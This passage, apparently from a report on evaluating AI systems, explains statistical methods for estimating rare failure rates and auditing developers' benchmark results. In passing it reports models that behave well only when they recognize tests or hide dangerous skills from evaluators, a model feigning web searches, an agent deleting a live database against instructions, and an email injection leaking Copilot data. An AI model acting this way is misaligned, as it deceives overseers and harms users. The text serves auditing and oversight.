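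This correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same 1.5% flag rate would give an estimated true rate of 1.1%. If it were 1.5%, the estimate would be zero. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 harmless conversations with reliable human labels. Even then, uncertainty about false alarms alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.34% to 0.78% for the true rate.

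False alarms also hide trends. If the true rate halved to 0.28%, the share of conversations the grader flags would fall by only one-sixth, to 1.25%.

Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They measure the grader's errors on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample. A set of clear-cut examples would make the grader seem more accurate than it is on the borderline cases that occur in practice.

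### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known published estimates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They describe how often users showed possible signs of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
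| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

When rates are this low, even rare grader errors can distort the estimates. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, the grader has 100 chances a week to wrongly count someone who sends 100 messages. A false-alarm rate of 0.001% per message would wrongly flag about 0.1% of such users, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to medical tests for rare diseases, and warns that its estimates "may change materially".

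The table also doesn't show how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesirable responses in real use by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't publish the rates before or after the update. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI did publish scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, but said these scores don't represent ordinary use.

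More than 170 clinicians helped, and some of them rated over 1,800 responses. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a grader that perfectly matched one clinician would still often disagree with another. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the prevalence estimates without its conversation records. The announcement gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or error rates for the grader, so readers can't apply the correction above.

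### Predicting failure rates before release

Usage records can also help predict how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues took the start of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tools. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the two sets of results.

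Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model, partly because many had hardly changed.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software that regenerated the answers and the software that serves real users.

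The same grader produced both sets of figures, so a mistake it made consistently would appear in both. Comparing them tests the forecast but does not show whether the grader was accurate.

### When the sample contains no failures

A surveyor looking for a very rare failure may find none. This does not show that the true rate is zero. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is

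$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

and the chance of detecting at least one is 1 minus this. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system has no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper limit is about 0.1%. At that rate, a service with 100 million uses a day could still have 100,000 failures a day.

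The table gives the chance that a sample contains no failures at all:

| True failure rate | 300 cases | 3,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 test cases with no failures. Kaur (2026) uses such calculations in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to argue that safety benchmarks are more useful for common failures than their critics claim, and much less useful for rare ones. Suppose a developer says it has halved a failure rate, and a benchmark of 520 prompts finds no failures. If the old rate was 1%, this result is nearly 14 times as likely at half that rate as at the old one, so it is good evidence for the claim. If the old rate was 0.1%, the chance of finding no failures is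 59% at the old rate and 77% at half that rate, so the result provides almost no evidence either way.

Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's records to try to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, the upper limit that the rule of three gives for 100,000 cases with no failures. They note that their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

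### Clusters, changing use and models that notice tests

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean conversations came from 100 users with 30 conversations each. Like benchmark questions about the same passage, one user's conversations are not independent. If the correlation within a user's conversations is 0.2, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{3000}{1 + 29 \times 0.2} \approx 441$$

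and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. A sample without failures gives no way of estimating this correlation, so the surveyor has to take it from earlier data. The most cautious choice is to count only the 100 users, which gives a limit of about 3%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of use that the surveyor sampled. Suppose a company adds a feature for managing bank accounts, and the feature soon makes up 10% of use and fails 2% of the time. Those failures alone make the overall failure rate at least 0.2%, twice the limit from the earlier sample, even though that limit was correct when the surveyor drew the sample.

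Such changes can happen quickly. For the median kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Someone who compared one week of use from each model could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

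If the 3,000 cases were tests instead of real conversations, the model may also have recognized some of them as tests. If it recognized 80% and behaved well for that reason, only the other 600 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 0.5%.

Models are less likely to tell that they are being tested when the test starts from a real conversation. When Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the copies labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test cases as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. They labelled conversations that the researchers had regenerated as tests at most 2.6 times as often as real ones. A model might still behave differently in real use if it inferred that the company was watching.

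### Estimating the chance of a very rare answer

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that happens once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Measuring such a rate by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce this work by focusing on unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

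In an invented example, a tester starts 1,000 answers to the same prompt and pauses them all after 20 words. Each has a weight of 0.001. Ten of them, with a combined weight of 0.01, look as if they might turn abusive. The tester replaces these ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002, and reduces the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000. If 50 of the copies turn abusive and none of the other answers do, the estimated chance of an abusive answer is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%.

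In practice, the tester pauses several times to redistribute attention among the answers. Guessing badly about which answers look promising makes the estimate less precise but never biases it, because the weights cancel out the extra attention those answers get. Liu and colleagues choose answers using the model's internal activations, which outsiders usually can't see.

The method estimates the failure rate for one prompt. To estimate the rate across all use, a surveyor would have to repeat it for a sample of real prompts and average the results. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses related techniques to estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. It notes that work on models in public use will have to consider the variety of users' prompts.

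### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, choosing each attempt based on the results of the last. They can find failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss, and one reproducible example proves that a failure is possible. But their success rate does not estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. If red teamers break a model in 40 out of 100 attempts, that 40% depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the model. As with comprehension audits, the surveyor has to report deliberately chosen cases separately from random ones.

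An unsuccessful search can be good evidence of safety if the searchers would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign with a 90% chance of producing harm from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. Failure would then be nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. Getting equally strong evidence from a fixed benchmark could take about 4,400 prompts if the two models' failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also had an 85% chance of producing harm from an acceptable model, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with that model as with a dangerous one. Red teamers should therefore test their methods on models known to be acceptable as well as on dangerous ones.

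### Stopping early without fooling yourself

Auditors who pay experts to judge each case want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this. An auditor who checks the result after every case and stops the first time it is significant will eventually report a problem even in a system that meets the standard.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, similar to betting, that lets an auditor stop testing at any time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system performs below the standard. If the system meets the standard, the bets cannot make money on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a failure as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of failing a system that meets the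 standard.

Suppose a medical chatbot is supposed to be right at least 90% of the time for every large group of patients. An auditor suspects that it is right only 70% of the time for patients who write in Spanish. After each case, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at 70% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90%:

$$\text{wrong answer: } \frac{0.30}{0.10} = 3 \qquad\qquad \text{right answer: } \frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 0.78$$

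If 5 of the first 14 answers are wrong, the stake is 3⁵ × (7/9)⁹, or about 25, and the auditor can stop. The auditor may also switch to another group of patients whenever the results suggest it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, such audits sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases.

The auditor has shown that the chatbot falls short for some group, but has not estimated its average accuracy. When the audit finds nothing, a second test can show that this auditor's strategy is not uncovering a problem. That would show that the chatbot works well for every large group only if the strategy would eventually have found any large group for which it didn't.

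### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Developers also worry about kinds of failure that have not appeared in testing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If 40 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 agent sessions, the chance that the next session will include a new kind is about 4%.

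A developer who keeps testing until this estimate looks low enough may stop too soon, because the estimate will sometimes be low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use another betting method to calculate an upper limit that remains valid no matter when testing stops. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified failures and software had sorted them into 538 categories.

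The chance of a new kind of failure started at around 15% and was still not far below 10% after 3,000 sessions. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions, all with reliable labels, to certify that the chance was below 10%. Using a cheap automatic grader and checking only some of its labels reduced the reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The cheap grader therefore makes sense only when sessions cost much less than expert labels.

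These results depend on how finely the researchers divided the failures. At most 1,033 failed sessions fell into 538 categories, an average of fewer than two each, so new categories were bound to keep appearing. With 20 broad categories, testing could have stopped much sooner. Li and colleagues suggest a more practical definition, in which a failure is new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it.

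If testers oversample some tasks and know by how much, they can weight the results to match expected use. They can't correct this way for changes in use they don't know about. The limit also gives every new kind of failure equal weight, whether it causes a spelling mistake or shuts down a hospital. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage.

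### Why incident registries don't give failure rates

Incident registries collect public reports of AI failures, including some that testers would not think to look for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In one, a coding agent on the programming site Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In another, researchers demonstrated that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to customers.

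Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This does not mean that 24% of agent failures, let alone 24% of agents, cause harm, because the registry includes many weaknesses that security researchers reported before anyone exploited them. In the full registry, 285 records are reports and demonstrations by researchers, and only 5 of these involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. When Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share rose from 24% to 40%.

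A registry also doesn't record how many tasks each system completed, so it can't give a failure rate. Suppose it contains 40 failures of agent A and 10 of agent B. If A completed 40 million tasks and B completed one million, B had ten times as many reported failures per task. Even that comparison could be wrong, because journalists may cover one company more than the other. NASA's voluntary reporting system for flight safety has the same problem, and NASA warns that its reports cannot be used to measure how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend.

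Registries are more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to hijack an agent. The registry has 92 records of agents failing without any attacker, as in the Replit case, while InjecAgent has no such cases. A surveyor could write test cases from those records, then use a random sample of real sessions to estimate how often such failures occur.

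### Who can read the records

Most of the methods in this section need conversation records, which normally only the developer has. Removing names from the records before sharing them does not always protect users, since a rare illness and a home town may be enough to identify someone.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead. In 2023 and 2024, researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their anonymized chats, in a dataset called WildChat. Williams and colleagues tested whether these chats could replace OpenAI's own records by having three newer models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations each. The predicted failure rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent OpenAI records. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given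 misbehaviour 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is useful for a rough estimate, but too inaccurate to check a claim that a failure rate has fallen by a third. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because the conversations came from ChatGPT users.

An evaluator could get better data without taking any conversations out of the company. The evaluator would choose the random numbers that select the sample, read the selected records on the company's computers after software had removed personal details, and take away only the totals. The published result would list the kinds of use missing from the log.

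The evaluator would still need to know whether the log was complete. To check, the evaluator could hold several hundred conversations through anonymous accounts beforehand, keep copies, and then look for them in the log. Any missing conversations would show that the log had gaps, and comparing the others with the copies would show whether their text had been changed.

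## Checking developers' results by repeating a random sample

As with conversation logs, an evaluator can check benchmark results by comparing a small part of the developer's record with an independent copy. Developers often run thousands of tasks before a release, and few outsiders could afford to repeat them all. But if the evaluator picks tasks at random, repeating a few hundred is enough to estimate how far off the developer's total is. The Gujarat trial checked pollution readings in a similar way, by repeating some of them.

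The design has five steps:

1. The developer runs the whole test and commits to the complete results, so that it can't change them later without others noticing.
2. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the full list.
3. The evaluator repeats those tasks under conditions agreed in advance, including the model version, prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules.
4. The evaluator compares each repeat with the developer's result for that task and works out the average difference.
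5. The evaluator adds that difference to the developer's total and publishes the corrected score with its margin of error.

### Correcting the score

Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 1,600 of 2,000 tasks, or 80%. An evaluator repeats 200 of them, with these invented results:

| | Evaluator: pass | Evaluator: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: pass | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Developer: fail | 3 | 37 | 40 |
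| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The repeats overturn 15 passes and 3 failures, a net loss of 12 passes in 200 tasks, or 6 points. The corrected score is therefore 74%. Statisticians call this calculation the difference estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \bar x_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

Here *x* is the developer's result for a task (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), *y* is the evaluator's result, and the first term is the developer's average over all *N* tasks. The sum covers the *n* repeated tasks, and *s*<sub>d</sub>² is the variance of the differences. In the example the difference is −1 for 15 tasks, +1 for 3 and 0 for the other 182, which gives a variance of 0.086 and

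$$SE = \sqrt{0.9 \times \frac{0.086}{200}} \approx 0.020$$

The 95% confidence interval is 74% plus or minus 3.9 points. An evaluator who ignored the developer's results and used only the 200 repeats would also get 74%, but with a margin of about 5.8 points.

Using the developer's results narrows the interval because it removes much of the random variation from sampling. If the sample had contained 166 of the developer's passes instead of 160, and the repeats had again overturned 15 passes and 3 failures, the repeats alone would have given 77%. The corrected score would still have been 74%, because the sample affects it only through the differences between the developer's results and the repeats.

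The 3.9-point margin applies to the score the evaluator would have got by repeating all 2,000 tasks once. The margin for generalized accuracy is larger, about 4.3 points, because the 2,000 tasks are themselves a sample. With the repeats alone, it would be 6.1 points.

Survey statisticians call this two-stage design double sampling. They measure a large sample with an easy method, then measure a random part of it with a more reliable method that takes more work. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to machine-learning predictions, correcting them with a small set of trusted measurements. The paper notes that its estimator for an average is the difference estimator from survey sampling. This estimator does not assume that the predictions are accurate, so it works here even if the developer's results are badly wrong, and inaccurate results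 only make the confidence interval wider.

The interval can even become wider than the one from the repeats alone. Suppose the repeats had overturned 30 passes and 18 failures. The corrected score would still be 74%, but its margin would be 6.4 points, compared with 5.8 from the repeats alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, which here are the developer's results. A weight of about 0.36 would reduce the margin to 5.4 points.

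An evaluator also has to decide how many repeats to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study as if predictions were trusted measurements will collect too few real measurements, while those who ignore the predictions may lose efficiency. In the original example, reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 590 repeats with the developer's results and 960 without them.

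### Committing before the draw

The evaluator must not draw the sample until the developer has committed to its results. Suppose the developer's 2,000 results give a score of 80%, but 120 of them are false passes, so the true score is 74%. A random sample of 200 will include about 12 of the false passes. A developer that knew the sample in advance could correct those 12 and report 79.4%, and the evaluator would find nothing wrong.

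Election officials in Colorado have a good procedure for preventing this. Machines scan the state's paper ballots and record how they read each one. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties whose machines can export these records to upload them by the tenth day after the election. The counties must also upload a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to produce a random number of at least 20 digits that determines which ballots to check. Members of an audit board from different parties compare those ballots with the machine's readings. If the evidence is too weak to confirm the result, officials draw more ballots, and if necessary the county counts them all by hand.

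An AI developer could likewise publish a hash of its results and keep the results private until after the sample is drawn. *MERGE* (2024), a paper on secure voting, warns that an audit may fail to limit the risk of a wrong outcome if officials have not properly committed to the machine's records before drawing the sample. Rolling dice in public to choose the tasks also protects the developer, because an evaluator choosing alone could pick the tasks most likely to embarrass the developer.

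A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the hash. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish tampering with evidence after committing to it from fabricating it beforehand. If a developer invented some results before publishing the hash, the file would still match, and the evaluator would have to find them by repeating tasks.

The developer should commit to the result for every task, along with the model's full answer, because checking subtotals instead would require repeating many more tasks. Stark (2023), whose formulas Colorado uses to decide how many ballots to check, gives the example of a presidential election in California. If the reported count was accurate, an audit that compared individual ballots would need to check about 70, while one that compared batch subtotals would need to check about 26,700 ballots.

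The model also has to stay the same between the two runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses seals and cameras to detect changes between inspections (IAEA, 2022). An evaluator with access to a model's weights could hash them before the first run and again before the repeats to check that they haven't changed.

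### Runs that nobody disclosed

Repeating a sample can check only the results in the record. Suppose the developer ran 3,000 tasks but left a category of 1,000 out of the record, and the model passed only 400 of those. The true score is 2,000 out of 3,000, or 67%, but the record shows 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. Because the recorded results are genuine, the evaluator could repeat all 2,000 tasks without discovering the omission. Repetition would also miss model variants that the developer tested and dropped, and a dangerous-capability test that it ran but never reported.

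Election auditors use a separate list to check that the record is complete. Colorado's counties must keep a list of their ballots independently of the voting system, and the number of machine records must match the list's count. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) warns that efficient audits are extremely sensitive to errors in this list. If the stated batch sizes are off by a proportion similar to the margin of victory, the audit may lose its guarantee.

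Whoever built a benchmark should supply the list of tasks, and the developer should provide a result for every task or a reason for leaving it out. Ghanem and Al-Bander want important records to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the record excludes. They describe a collection of web records in which 74 readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Each hash was correct but may have covered only the first part of the page.

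The evaluator can also draw the sample from a source outside the developer's report. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* proposes picking a physical ballot first and then looking for its record. An evaluator could likewise pick test runs at random from the developer's computing logs and ask for the results of each. Runs missing from the report could then be selected, provided the people who wrote the report could not also edit the logs.

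Nuclear inspectors have tried requiring plant operators to declare everything before learning what will be checked. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States. Every day, staff entered the contents of uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies into a computer "mailbox" before they knew whether an inspection would follow. The approach requires the plant to keep newly declared items available for an agreed time. IAEA inspectors made eight short-notice visits, and the trial found the approach practical for a large plant.

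AI developers could use a mailbox too. They would register each test before starting it and upload the results as soon as it finished, and evaluators would repeat some of the tests at unpredictable times. A developer would find it harder to run a test five times and report only the best run, because it would have registered all five. A developer could still run a test without registering it. The IAEA looks for undeclared activities separately, for example by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for traces of nuclear material. Computing bills and interviews with staff might reveal unregistered AI tests.

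A random sample of a developer's models can also miss the published one, which matters most. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) study scientists who use predictions to choose promising materials or designs. They show that errors that are rare among all candidates can be common among those chosen. Suppose 2% of a developer's model variants have greatly exaggerated scores, and an exaggerated score always beats an accurate one. If the developer publishes the highest-scoring of 30 variants, there is a 45% chance that its score is exaggerated. The evaluator should therefore repeat tasks on the published model, even after checking a random sample of the others.

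### Telling misreporting from ordinary variation

Some repeats will differ from the developer's results even if everyone is honest, because the model's answers vary randomly. With the within-task variance of 0.06 used in earlier examples, two honest runs would disagree on about 2 × 0.06 = 12% of tasks, or 24 of 200, so a single pass that fails when repeated is no reason to accuse anyone of dishonesty.

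If the developer reported its results honestly, however, the repeats should overturn about as many passes as failures. A model with a 70% chance of passing a task has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of passing first and failing on the repeat, and the same chance of failing first and passing on the repeat. In the example, the repeats overturned 15 passes and 3 failures. If each of these 18 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 15 overturned passes would have been about 0.4%.

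The imbalance shows that something other than ordinary variation affected the results, but the cause may not be dishonesty. The evaluator may have used a worse set-up, or a website that some tasks need may have stopped working. The developer may also have published its luckiest run.

To check a developer's reported results, the evaluator can start by rescoring the saved answers. If a computer program scores them, the same answer should get the same score every time. If an answer reported as a pass fails the agreed scoring rule, the report was wrong, even if the model passes the task on another attempt.

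If the saved answers do pass, the evaluator can run the doubtful tasks many more times. Suppose 15 passes were overturned, and the model fails each of those tasks 20 more times in a row. Those failures suggest that its chance of passing any one of the tasks is below about 14%. At that rate, the model would have to try about 107 such tasks to pass 15 by luck, and it would fail the other 92. The developer reported only 40 failures in the whole sample, so luck is a poor explanation. The evaluator should then run the tasks on the developer's own set-up. If the model still fails, the developer has to explain where the saved answers came from.

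The IAEA has to allow for variation too, because two measurements of the same uranium rarely agree exactly. It uses pairs of past measurements to estimate how large measurement error usually is, then tests whether such error could explain the difference between the operator's figure and the inspector's. AI evaluators could build a similar record by having two honest teams repeat the same tasks. They should also prefer tests whose results vary little, because a developer could hide an exaggeration of several points in a noisy benchmark. The IAEA likewise warns that poor measurements make it easier to conceal a diversion of nuclear material.

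### Finding false results

An evaluator may only want to know whether the developer's record contains false results, not to estimate a corrected score. One clear fabrication is enough to prove misreporting, though it is little help in estimating how far the score is wrong.

A check that finds no discrepancies is reassuring only if the sample is fairly large. By the rule of three, if a checker repeats 60 randomly chosen results and finds no discrepancies, up to about 5% of all the results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If 5% were wrong and all of them were false passes, a reported score of 80% should be 75%.

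The IAEA plans its inspections with a formula that also takes account of the total number of items:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of false ones that would matter, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Inspectors find *D* by dividing the amount of material that someone would want to divert by the average amount in each item. In the same way, an AI evaluator who wants to detect a 5-point exaggeration on 2,000 tasks would look for 100 false passes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the formula gives:

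| False results among 2,000 | Score error if all are false passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 30 |
| 100 | 5 points | 60 |
| 20 | 1 point | 279 |
| 2 | 0.1 points | 1,553 |

An evaluator worried only about exaggeration can sample just the 1,600 reported passes, which takes 48 checks instead of 60. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may have reported successes as failures. If 100 of the 400 reported failures are false, checking 12 randomly chosen reported failures is enough. Neither sample alone can correct the overall score, because each misses errors in the other direction.

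These figures are correct only if the evaluator recognizes every false result among those checked. If the evaluator recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 false results in 60 checks drops from 95% to about 78%.

Manufacturers use a related method called acceptance sampling. They inspect a random sample from a shipment and accept the whole shipment if the sample contains no more than a set number of faulty items. A limit of zero is often too strict. If 1% of the results in a developer's record have harmless clerical errors, 60 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one. Checking 200 results and allowing up to four errors works better, because a record with 1% errors would pass about 95% of the time and one with 5% errors only about 3% of the time. The limit should apply to errors found by marking saved answers again. If the model were run again instead,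 ordinary variation between runs would often produce more than four disagreements.

Colorado's audits check only whether the right candidate won. In a risk-limiting audit, officials set a maximum chance that a wrong outcome will go uncorrected. In Colorado, that limit is at most 5% for statewide contests when officials compare ballots with machine records. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, stress that such an audit does not ensure the exact count is right. If the reported count is accurate, halving the margin of victory roughly doubles the number of ballots officials must compare with machine records. In an audit that doesn't use those records, it increases the number they must check about fourfold. Similarly, an AI evaluator could confirm that one model beats another by 20 points with far fewer repeats than it would take to estimate either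 score precisely.

The state has audited every election since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system, according to the Colorado Department of State (2025). When an audit finds discrepancies, the secretary of state can order counties to adjust their preliminary results, according to Verified Voting. In the benchmark example, correcting only the discrepancies found would lower the score from 80% to 79.4%, which would not be enough because errors probably remain in the 1,800 tasks nobody repeated.

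### What repetition cannot reveal

Election audits start from the paper ballots, so they can't detect a problem with the ballots themselves. Bernhard and colleagues recommend first checking that officials have stored and accounted for every ballot properly. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) adds that an audit checks only the count, so it could still confirm the result if ineligible people voted or someone forced others to vote a certain way.

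Repeating a benchmark has the same limitation. If the answer key is wrong for 100 tasks, the developer and the evaluator will mark the same correct answers as failures. Their results may match perfectly even though the score is wrong. More repeats would not remove this bias, so experts have to examine the tasks and the answer key.

Repeating a test also won't detect contamination, because a model that memorized the answers can reproduce them both times. New tasks could reveal it, but a lower score on those should not count as misreporting, since the developer may have reported the original score accurately.

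Repetition also cannot detect a model that behaves differently under test, since both runs are tests. If the model hides a dangerous skill from its developer, it may hide it from the evaluator as well, and both will record the same failures. A model that follows safety rules only when it recognizes a test could get the same excellent score twice.
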